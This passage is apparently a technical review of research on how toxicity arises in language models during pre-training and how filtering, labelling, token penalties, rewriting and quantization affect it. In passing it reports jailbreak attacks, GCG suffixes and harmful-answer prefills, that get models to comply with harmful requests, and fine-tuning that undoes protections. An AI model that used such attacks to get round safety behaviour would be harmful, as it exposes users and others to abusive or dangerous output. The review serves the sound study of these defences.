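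To connect the probes with output, Qian and colleagues built a steering vector from the checkpoint halfway through pre-training and added it to the activations of AmberChat, the finished chat model. At a strength of 0.5, the toxic share of AmberChat's ToxiGen responses fell by about half, with almost no change in perplexity. A direction that separates toxic from benign text halfway through pre-training therefore still affects what the finished model writes. The test doesn't show how much toxic text the halfway checkpoint would have written.

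The effect may also have little to do with toxicity in particular. The team steered AmberChat with vectors for truthfulness and for stereotypes, and fine-tuned it on truthful answers. None of these changes used examples labelled for toxicity, but all of them lowered it:

| Change to AmberChat | Toxic share on ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 36.6% |
| Truthfulness vector, halfway checkpoint | 3.6% | 33.6% |
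| Truthfulness vector, AmberChat | 3.2% | 33.9% |
| Stereotype vector, halfway checkpoint | 6.0% | 35.2% |
| Stereotype vector, AmberChat | 8.2% | 35.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on truthful answers | 0.2% | 23.6% |

ToxiGen's hateful statements are often false generalisations about a group, which might explain why the truthfulness vectors worked. The result in the last row, however, is probably due to the fine-tuned model being too damaged to produce much coherent text, since its MMLU score of 23.6 per cent is below the level of guessing.

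### When a model can play a cruel or rude character

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) searched 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B for directions in the activations that correspond to four traits: evil, impolite, sycophantic and humorous. "Impolite", which covers rude and hostile replies, is closest to toxicity. An evil answer can be civil, such as advice to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet.

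A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex, who was either malicious or harmless, and had the model continue the description. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. From those that passed both tests, the team built a steering vector $v$, called a persona vector, in the usual way, as the difference between the average activations for the two characters. To steer a model, they added it at one layer, scaled to the size of that model's activations:

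$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ is its typical length in the model being steered, and $c$ is the strength. If the typical length is 40 and $c$ is 0.1, the added vector has a length of 4. Activations change greatly in size during pre-training, so a vector of fixed length would steer some checkpoints more strongly than others.

Steering first worked after about 0.22 per cent of pre-training, or 12 to 13 billion tokens. By then, the evil vector had roughly its full effect, while the humorous vector barely worked even at the end of pre-training. The directions these vectors represent may have formed earlier, because the model at earlier checkpoints could not write enough coherent text in character to build a vector from.

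The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, although two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. The similarity rose steadily during pre-training. The evil continuations also showed more cruelty for its own sake as training went on.

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite trait, DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic ones, and the final reinforcement learning stage added little. This fits the earlier evidence that DPO makes a model use its toxic abilities less without removing them.

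The results for Apertus-8B were similar but less complete. Its first public checkpoint comes after 1.4 per cent of pre-training, too late to test the 0.22 per cent figure. Evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus chat model, so vectors from early in pre-training do not always work on the later chat model.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how a model behaves when a description or an added vector pushes it towards a trait. Without steering, continuations of neutral prompts were hardly ever evil. In one comparison they averaged 1.5 out of 100, and steering raised the average by 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5. Most continuations probably stayed harmless while a minority changed a great deal. A model could therefore have a direction for rudeness early in pre-training and still rarely be rude without steering.

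### How toxic is the text that each checkpoint writes?

The most direct test would be to run RealToxicityPrompts on every checkpoint, but few such results have been published. The LLM360 project releases ToxiGen scores for its models, according to *Crystal* (2024), a paper on one of them. A single score for a finished model does not show when the toxicity appeared.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tracked generated toxicity over pre-training in a model with 124 million weights. They repeatedly sampled 4,096 texts without a prompt and averaged their Detoxify scores. The model trained in the ordinary way ended with an average of 0.0141, about the same as if 58 of the texts had scored 1 and the rest 0.

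The model's small size may not matter much, since Wang, Ping and colleagues found similar toxicity in models of very different sizes. The short training run is a bigger problem. It used 3.3 billion tokens, fewer than Amber had processed at its first checkpoint, so it can't show how toxicity changes over the trillions of tokens that follow in a modern run.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether it matters when detoxification begins. They took ordinary checkpoints from 50 and 90 per cent of the way through training and trained them for the remaining tokens on text in which a special token marked each sentence as acceptable or not. Neither model became as non-toxic as one trained on marked text from the start, and the later switch worked less well. The later switch also left only a fifth as much marked text to learn from, so the experiment can't show whether it worked less well for that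 reason or because toxic habits become harder to undo as training continues.

Comparisons of finished models offer some indirect evidence. Meta's OPT-175B wrote more toxic continuations than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. *OPT* (2022) suggests that unmoderated social media text in OPT-175B's training data made the model more likely both to produce toxic text and to detect it. Even if both abilities come from the same data, they could appear at different times during training. The three models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of social media text.

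Toxicity measurements from early in pre-training are also hard to interpret because the model cannot yet write coherent text. An untrained model picks tokens almost at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its output tends to score as harmless, like the incoherent text from overly steered models. Suppose 4 per cent of a model's coherent continuations are toxic at every checkpoint, and its incoherent ones never score as toxic. If the coherent share rises from 20 to 95 per cent, measured toxicity rises from 0.8 to 3.8 per cent. This increase could be mistaken for the model learning to be toxic, although it comes entirely from the model writing coherent text more often.

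Qian and colleagues give an example in which AmberChat's answer to a question about the price of the 1992 Olympics turned into repetitions of "the cost of the cost" as perplexity rose from 4.5 to 6.7. The repeated text is non-toxic but no better as an answer.

Scoring only coherent continuations, as in the persona study, removes most of this effect. But very few continuations would be coherent at the earliest checkpoints, and these might be unusual, for example because the model had memorised them. It would be better to report separately the share of continuations that are coherent and the toxicity of those continuations. Toxic and non-toxic prompts also need separate curves, because an early checkpoint makes little use of its prompt and probably responds to both similarly.

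### Can a model be more toxic than its training data?

Xu, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leashing the Inner Demons* that language models amplify the toxicity in their training data. They gave GPT-2 Large 5,000 prompts for short stories and used Perspective to score the toxicity of up to 200 tokens of each continuation. When each token was drawn from the 10 most likely, the continuations averaged 0.216, compared with 0.133 for 5,000 samples of WebText, GPT-2's training corpus.

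They attribute the difference to GPT-2's probabilities, which are slightly flatter than the word frequencies in WebText and so make rare words too likely. Even a small error adds up over a long text. If a swear word makes up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, it will appear in about 18 per cent of 200-token texts. If the model doubles that probability, it will appear in about 33 per cent.

This explanation cannot account for the figure of 0.216, because the program draws from only 10 tokens, which already excludes rare words. The prompts are a more likely cause. One asks for a story about a god who hunts other gods, and that sort of fiction contains more violence and insults than an average web page. A fair test would give GPT-2 the first half of WebText documents and compare its continuations with the real second halves. Until someone runs that test, amplification remains a plausible but unproven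 hypothesis.

The results on sampling are more convincing, because they compare the same model on the same prompts:

| Sampling setting | Story prompts | Highly toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| More candidate tokens (larger top-k) | More toxic overall | Less toxic |
| Larger nucleus | Little change up to a threshold of about 0.9, then more toxic | Less toxic |
| Lower temperature | Less toxic | More toxic |
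| Beam search with more beams | Relatively toxic | Much more toxic |

Beam search keeps several candidate texts and selects the one with the highest overall probability. Cautious sampling avoids toxic words after an ordinary prompt, when they are mostly among the unlikely tokens, but selects them after an abusive prompt, when they are among the likely ones. Raising top-k from 10 to 40 candidates modestly reduced toxicity on the toxic prompts, from 0.492 to 0.470.

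Sampling could therefore change the shape of a toxicity curve over checkpoints. A model's predictions are much flatter early in training, so a nucleus of 90 per cent may contain thousands of tokens instead of a few dozen. The same setting then allows far more rare words at an early checkpoint than at a late one.

### Why one checkpoint can mislead

Comparing one early checkpoint with one late one can miss abrupt changes in between. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo3-32B a few sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was not 4. The model could either do the arithmetic or continue the pattern. Its accuracy was 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

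Training loss and scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout. One further training step hardly changed the answers, so the swings were not just noise from the latest step. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial solutions compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which prevails.

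They did not measure toxicity, which may well be steadier than what they did measure. A continuation test averages over thousands of ordinary predictions, much as the training loss does, whereas their tasks deliberately set two strategies against each other. Two of their other results are closer to toxicity. When they fine-tuned different checkpoints on insecure computer code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. They also gave two checkpoints, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, the same post-training, then tried to break their safety behaviour by supplying the first words of a harmful answer. The attack failed in 53 per cent of cases on the earlier checkpoint and 21 per cent on the later one. The team had picked these two because one did especially well and the other especially badly on its other tests, so a typical pair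 would probably differ less.

Qian and colleagues took their halfway vector from a single checkpoint. Most of the 17 checkpoints in the persona study are much further apart than the 20 billion tokens that separated success from failure in OLMo3-32B. Testing several neighbouring checkpoints at each stage would show whether a difference in toxicity between stages is larger than the ordinary variation between neighbouring checkpoints.

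## Should toxic text be removed from the pre-training data?

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning to write toxic text by filtering the pre-training corpus, using a classifier to score each document and deleting those above a threshold. The argument for filtering is strongest for open models. DPO leaves much of a model's ability to write toxic text in place, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out a steering vector. If the model never learned to write toxic text, developers would not need to suppress that ability, and later fine-tuning could not uncover it.

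### What filtering achieves and what it costs

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared two filters by training Pythia-1B from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they removed examples containing words from a banned list, and for a third, examples that scored above 0.25 on the Detoxify classifier. They replaced the removed examples with clean text, so all three models had the same amount of data. Toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.591 without filtering, 0.448 with the word list and 0.357 with the classifier. Perplexity hardly changed, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell only from 50.9 to 49.1 per cent.

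The strict filter roughly halved the share of continuations that were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, the fall in toxicity probability from 0.591 to 0.357 over 25 draws would mean that this share fell from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent. But more than a third of all prompts still produced at least one toxic continuation, as did about half of the toxic prompts. Detoxify also both selected the text and scored the output, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is.

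Filtering can also make models worse at some tasks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports on 28 models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on differently selected data. Toxicity filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it, so developers have to decide which matters more to them. Later fine-tuning reduced these effects without eliminating them. The filters also lowered average scores on question answering, and a heavy filter that kept 76 per cent of the data lowered them more than a light one that kept 95 per cent. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, raised the average score. DeepMind's filtered model was also worse at recognising toxicity.

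Part of this drawback may come simply from having less varied text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights did better with the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough. For the full 240-trillion-token archive, the team estimates that this would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. They tested filters for language, repetition and general quality, not toxicity, and mainly measured loss. Their results weaken the idea that bad text necessarily makes a model less capable, but don't show how it affects how toxic the model's output is.

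### Adding 4chan text to a clean corpus

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after detoxification. Toxic text makes the base model more toxic, but it may also give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which developers can suppress with less damage to its other capabilities.

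The argument starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so that the directions for different features must overlap. The team defines the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose a network has to fit three features into two dimensions. If their directions are spread evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Steering along the third direction would then barely affect the others.

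To see whether more data has this effect, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with four dimensions. The data came from three generators that cycled through the same four symbols in different ways, producing 12 distinct sequences. With 12 features in four dimensions, at least one must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. One generator contributed less data than the others, and its features were more entangled. As the team increased that generator's share of the data, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average of the rest.

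This supports the idea for artificial sequences, but toxic language is harder to separate from its surroundings because it shares most of its words and nearly all of its grammar with ordinary language. The team therefore repeated the test with OLMo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. They combined a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up 0 to 25 per cent of the data in steps of 5. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the 4chan share rose. They trained two models on each mixture.

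More 4chan text made the models better at recognising toxic ToxiGen statements. The team also trained a linear probe on each attention head of the clean model and of the 25 per cent model. Average probe accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher with 4chan text (95 per cent confidence interval). More heads also reached especially high accuracy, which is more useful for steering because steering intervenes only on the best heads.

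They then found the vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 of the nearest 50 were toxic for the clean model and about 11 for the 25 per cent model. Both lists also contain names of groups, such as "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the 25 per cent model. Steering away from these directions could suppress harmless mentions of these groups, much as biased classifiers do, but the study did not test this.

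### Is the toxic mixture better at the same loss?

The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text, the mixture that gave the lowest toxicity after steering. Toxicity scores are from Perspective and range from 0 to 100. The last column gives loss on ordinary web text, which measures how much each treatment damages the model. The prompt asked for respectful and unbiased text. Steering changed the output of 30 attention heads at three strengths.

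| Training data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
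| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is misleading, because a given strength does more damage to the model trained on 4chan. At the strong setting, its loss of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of 25, up from about 14 without steering. Some of its fall to 2.6 on ToxiGen may therefore come from lower-quality text.

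The 10 per cent model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 10 per cent model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The clean model's small lead on RealToxicityPrompts may come from its slightly higher loss. Linear interpolation between its medium and strong settings gives a score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, which is practically equal to the 10 per cent model's score.

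The case for adding toxic text is stronger when the intervention is mild. With weak steering, the 10 per cent model had toxicity scores of 16.3 and 20.1 and a loss of 2.65. The clean model with medium steering had a higher loss, 2.72, and was more toxic on both tests, though only slightly on RealToxicityPrompts. With the prompt alone, both models had a loss of 2.62, and the 10 per cent model was less toxic on both tests.

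Two untested explanations could account for the much larger advantage on ToxiGen. First, the team trained the probes for the attention heads on ToxiGen statements, so steering may work best on similar text. Second, the 4chan posts came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, whose hostility towards groups is probably closer to ToxiGen's hateful statements than to the general rudeness in RealToxicityPrompts.

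The results after ordinary post-training do not depend on steering strength. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general instruction data and applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Each cell gives the ToxiGen score, then the RealToxicityPrompts score.

| 4chan share | After supervised fine-tuning | Loss | After DPO | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 / 28.0 | 2.68 | 38.9 / 29.7 | 2.71 |
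| 5% | 38.4 / 26.2 | 2.69 | 33.9 / 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 / 25.8 | 2.73 | 26.9 / 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.2 / 26.4 | 2.75 | 29.3 / 16.0 | 2.75 |

The differences between mixtures are only about two points after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO they are large on both tests, at nearly the same loss. This is the best evidence for the paper's claim. However, DPO hardly detoxified the clean model. Lee and colleagues more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score with pairs written for that purpose, so a clean model trained on such pairs might close much of the gap.

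The team also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the 10 per cent model. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, and the steered 10 per cent model had a much higher loss than the steered clean model. Complying with harmful requests also differs from writing toxic text, so the result adds little to the case for training on toxic data.

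The paper claims to settle whether developers should filter toxic text, but it leaves several alternatives untested. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens in total. In a check with equal token counts, MMLU accuracy varied only between 31.2 and 32.8 per cent, but the team did not repeat the toxicity tests in that check. They also had no model with extra text from a polite forum, so some of the benefit may come from informal conversation, which C4 may lack, rather than from abuse. They added far more toxic text to a filtered corpus than the web normally contains, so a developer who simply does not filter may see a much smaller effect.

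### Removing knowledge and removing habits

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from research on biological weapons rather than toxic text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted open models to lack knowledge that could help someone make these weapons, even after hostile fine-tuning. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tested them on questions about related but harmless biology.

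Their filter had two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which took little computation and left less than 10 per cent of the corpus to check. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to delete. The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage.

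Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the targeted topics without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts.

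This resistance probably carries over to toxicity only in part. A model trained without any text about a laboratory technique can't easily infer it from the rest of its training data. But insults can be made from ordinary words such as "your", "brain" and "garbage", which a filtered model has already learned, so fine-tuning only has to teach it a tendency to combine them. Very little data may be enough for that, as it was for the toxic copy of GPT-2 in *DExperts*, although GPT-2's pre-training data already contained some toxic text. A direct test would fine-tune a filtered and an unfiltered model on abusive comments and count how many steps each takes to reach the same toxicity.

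For now, whether to remove toxic text depends partly on who will control the finished model. A company that runs its own chat model can apply DPO or steering every time, so it might benefit from leaving some toxic text in the corpus. If it releases the base model, users get the more toxic version. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 10 per cent mixture raised the untreated model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 31.2 to 46.1.

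### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

A developer can also leave toxic text in the corpus and mark it, so that the model learns what it looks like and when to avoid it. Korbak and colleagues mark text with special tokens, and the program that generates text starts with the token for acceptable text.

Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two similar methods in 2023. MEDA adds a numerical toxicity score to the training text, and INST adds a sentence that says whether the post is toxic. When Li and colleagues tested both on OLMo-1B, ToxiGen scores fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with MEDA and 19.0 with INST, but RealToxicityPrompts scores fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with MEDA and 30.1 with INST. These models are grouped with the clean baselines, which suggests that they were trained only on C4. If so, they had few toxic examples from which to learn the labels.

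Even labels that have nothing to do with toxicity can help. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, started each training document with the domain name of its source website, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The model received the name as input but did not have to predict it. They left the names out for the last 10 per cent of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way did as well on standard tests as an ordinary one trained on 50 per cent more data.

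The team then sampled 4,096 texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The model trained with web addresses, when started from Wikipedia's address, was several-fold less toxic than an ordinary model started from nothing. Starting the ordinary model from the address also reduced toxicity, but by less. A web address takes no effort to collect and doesn't depend on a toxicity classifier, which avoids some of the bias against dialects and minorities. But the test used no prompts other than the address. On RealToxicityPrompts, writing in the style of Wikipedia did not make CTRL less toxic than GPT-2, so an address may matter much less when the model is continuing an abusive sentence.

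Labels also let users choose toxic output, which developers may not want. Anyone running the model can prompt it with the toxic token or the address of an abusive forum as easily as with a non-toxic label.

### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

IF-Guide, a method from Coalson and colleagues, estimates how much each token in a training document contributes to the model's toxicity, whereas filters rate documents by how toxic they look. It uses influence functions, which approximate how a model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

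They first collect about 10,000 prompts with toxic or harmless continuations and compute how the weights would have to change to make each group more likely. Let $g_{\text{tox}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the average gradients for the two groups. The influence score of token $x_j$ in a training document is

$$S_j \approx (g_{\text{tox}} - g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

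where $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The last factor is the direction in which learning this token moves the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, the difference between the average gradients is $(2, -1)$, and $H$ leaves vectors unchanged. A token that moves the weights by $(0.5, 0)$ scores 1 and promotes toxicity, while one that moves them by $(0, 0.5)$ scores −0.5 and reduces it. Subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$ matters because commas and words such as "the" would otherwise score highly simply for making all text more likely.

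Deleting the text with the highest scores did not work well. With an ordinary influence function, removing the most influential 10 per cent of examples lowered toxicity by no more than a tenth. Removing half lowered it by a third and made perplexity 21 per cent worse. The final method therefore keeps the text but trains the model to avoid certain tokens. It selects those with the highest scores, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of the corpus. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens, the loss is

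$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to most tokens and lower probability to the selected ones.

The table shows toxicity probabilities for Pythia-1B from Detoxify, which was also used to select the toxic examples, and from a separate classifier trained on ToxiGen to detect veiled hostility. The table gives no perplexity for RAD, which steers generation with a reward model, because RAD excludes part of the vocabulary.

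| Method | Detoxify | ToxiGen classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.563 | 18.7 |
| Filtering with Detoxify | 0.357 | 0.410 | 18.6 |
| DPO | 0.433 | 0.406 | 19.1 |
| RAD | 0.138 | 0.278 | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.230 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide does best with both classifiers, but it cuts toxicity probability by a factor of nine according to Detoxify and only 2.4 according to the other. It raises perplexity much more than filtering does. The penalty may contribute to the increase, since the loss can fall without limit as the selected tokens become less likely.

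A Pythia model with 160 million weights scored a billion tokens in 7.5 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with 145 hours for a Llama model with a billion weights before the team's speed-ups. The small model's scores also worked for training larger models. At Pythia's rate, scoring Olmo 3's six trillion tokens would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, which would be feasible for a large developer, but nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

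The IF-Guide model learned to avoid toxic words rather than failing to learn them, although Coalson and colleagues conclude that their models never learned toxic representations. Their evidence is that, on prompts where the base model was about to produce a toxic word, the average probability of toxic words stayed below 0.004 in every layer of the IF-Guide model. In a DPO-trained model, it rose almost as high as in the base model and fell slightly only in the last three layers. However, when they added a vector to the final layer of the IF-Guide model to counter its learned aversion, toxicity probability rose to 1. A push that strong may simply make the model repeat one swear word, but one vector was still enough to undo the protection.

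The method may not have to start during pre-training. Training finished models further with the same loss lowered expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, close to the effect of training from scratch, and raised perplexity by at most 0.5 per cent. About 400 million tokens were enough to reduce toxicity substantially.

### Rewriting toxic passages

Rewriting keeps the subject matter of a toxic passage and replaces its wording. *Detoxification for LLM* describes a pipeline called HSPD that does this automatically. Qwen2.5-3B rewrites each text while a smaller model, fine-tuned on toxic text, identifies dangerous words. For the words that the toxic model favours most strongly over the main one, the program lowers the main model's scores:

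$$s' = s - \alpha\,|s_{\text{toxic}}|.$$

The strength $\alpha$ grows with the difference between the two models' predictions. If the main model gives an insult a score of 12 and the toxic model gives it 10, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 lowers the main model's score to 8. When the two models' predictions are nearly the same, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the program changes the scores little.

The pipeline produces several versions of each text and ranks them by a weighted average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original. With equal weights, a version with a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.85, while a version with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.79. The pipeline therefore keeps the first, even though it is slightly more toxic.

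Further training on the rewritten text cut GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability on ToxiGen from 0.54 to 0.18. The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 0.42, which is the result of the best earlier methods in its comparison. On a category of toxicity missing from the rewritten text, the probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19. When the team used only the rewriting prompt, without the toxic model or the ranking, toxicity probability on the categories the text did cover was 0.48, so most of the benefit came from suppressing the words the toxic model was most likely to produce.

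Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the share of distinct words in the output fell from 0.26 to 0.16. Detoxify, which scored the trained models, had also helped select the rewrites. A more basic limitation is that the experiment used a corpus of hate speech and models that had already finished pre-training. It therefore shows that rewritten hate speech is good material for detoxifying a model, but not what would happen if a developer rewrote the toxic passages in a web corpus and trained a new model on the result.

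*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that test. It rewrites harmful web text to keep the facts and explain the danger, and turns the worst examples into conversations in which the assistant declines a request. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on this material kept much more of their safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning. The two papers share most of their authors, and both are mainly about harmful requests rather than toxic language.

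### When to introduce safety data

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten text and refusals from the start. The rest began with text rated safe, and all but one of them received the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 per cent of training. In some runs the team also inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful text. The decoding method SafeBeam can then track ten possible continuations at once and drop the half in which the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next.

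The table lists the starting points that gave the safest models, measured by how often they went along with harmful requests or prompts.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | From the start |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

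With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all. This is evidence against filtering as a way to make models refuse, but it isn't very surprising, because deleting harmful text doesn't teach a model to decline requests, and the other models were trained on many refusals. The result doesn't apply to insults in ordinary continuations, where filtering does help.

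Introducing safety data earlier did not make the models less capable. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2 per cent when the data was present from the start and 36.1 per cent when it was absent. Introducing it earlier also made the models slightly more likely to answer harmless questions under ordinary sampling. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text best when the tags were present from the start. This may be why SafeBeam, which relies on the tags, usually worked best when they were introduced early.

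Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language before it learns about safety. But a later start also means less safety data, since a model that starts 60 per cent of the way through training trains with it for 240 billion tokens instead of 600 billion. They argue that quantity can't explain the results, because more safety data did not always make a model safer. That shows only that more isn't always better. There could still be an ideal amount, just as 10 per cent 4chan text worked better with steering than 5 or 20 per cent. To separate timing from quantity, they would have to give each model the same amount of safety data at a different point in training.

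## Does quantization make a model's text more or less toxic?

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually changes its toxicity little. At 3 or 4 bits, chat models told to write abuse often write less of it. There is less evidence about ordinary prompts, and most of it comes from older models. Any effect on toxicity is accidental, because developers quantize a finished model only to save memory, whereas they choose training data partly to control toxicity.

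### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the closest point on an evenly spaced grid. Four bits can represent 16 integers, and a symmetrical grid uses the 15 from −7 to 7. For a group of weights $w$, the grid step $s$, the stored integer $q$ and the restored weight $\hat w$ are

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{7}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat w = s\,q.$$

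Suppose the weights are 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04. The step is 0.70/7 = 0.1, so the integers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the restored weights are 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. No error can be larger than half a step, here 0.05, but the smallest weight has disappeared. At 8 bits the integers run from −127 to 127, and at 3 bits only from −3 to 3:

| Bits | Step | Restored weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.700, −0.320, 0.110, 0.039 |
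| 4 | 0.1 | 0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.700, −0.233, 0, 0 |

One large weight makes the grid coarser for all the weights that share it. If the first weight were 2.80, the 4-bit step would be 0.4 and the other three weights would become −0.4, 0 and 0. Programs therefore usually divide the weights into small groups and store a separate step for each.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of LLaMA-3.1-8B as 15.0 gigabytes at 16 bits, 8.6 at 8 bits, 5.3 at 4 bits and 3.9 at 3 bits. The 4-bit version is more than a quarter of the original size, probably because some parts, such as the token embeddings, stay at 16 bits.

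Rounding the weights causes errors in the logits. If these errors were random, they would on average make unlikely words slightly more likely and likely words slightly less likely. Suppose an error is equally likely to raise or lower a word's logit by 0.5. A swear word with a probability of 0.001 then has an average probability of 0.00113, while one with a probability of 0.9 has an average of 0.891. Random errors should therefore make a model a little more toxic after a harmless prompt and a little less toxic after a prompt that makes abuse almost certain. This is only a rough expectation, because real rounding errors are not random and are the same every time the model runs. Most of the experiments below also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so an error matters only if it changes which token is most likely.

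### How GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant reduce the error

An error in a weight changes a layer's output more when the weight's input is large, and errors in different weights can cancel out. Three common methods are therefore designed to keep each layer's output, rather than each weight, close to the original. They run the model on a small sample of ordinary text, called calibration text, to measure the inputs each layer receives.

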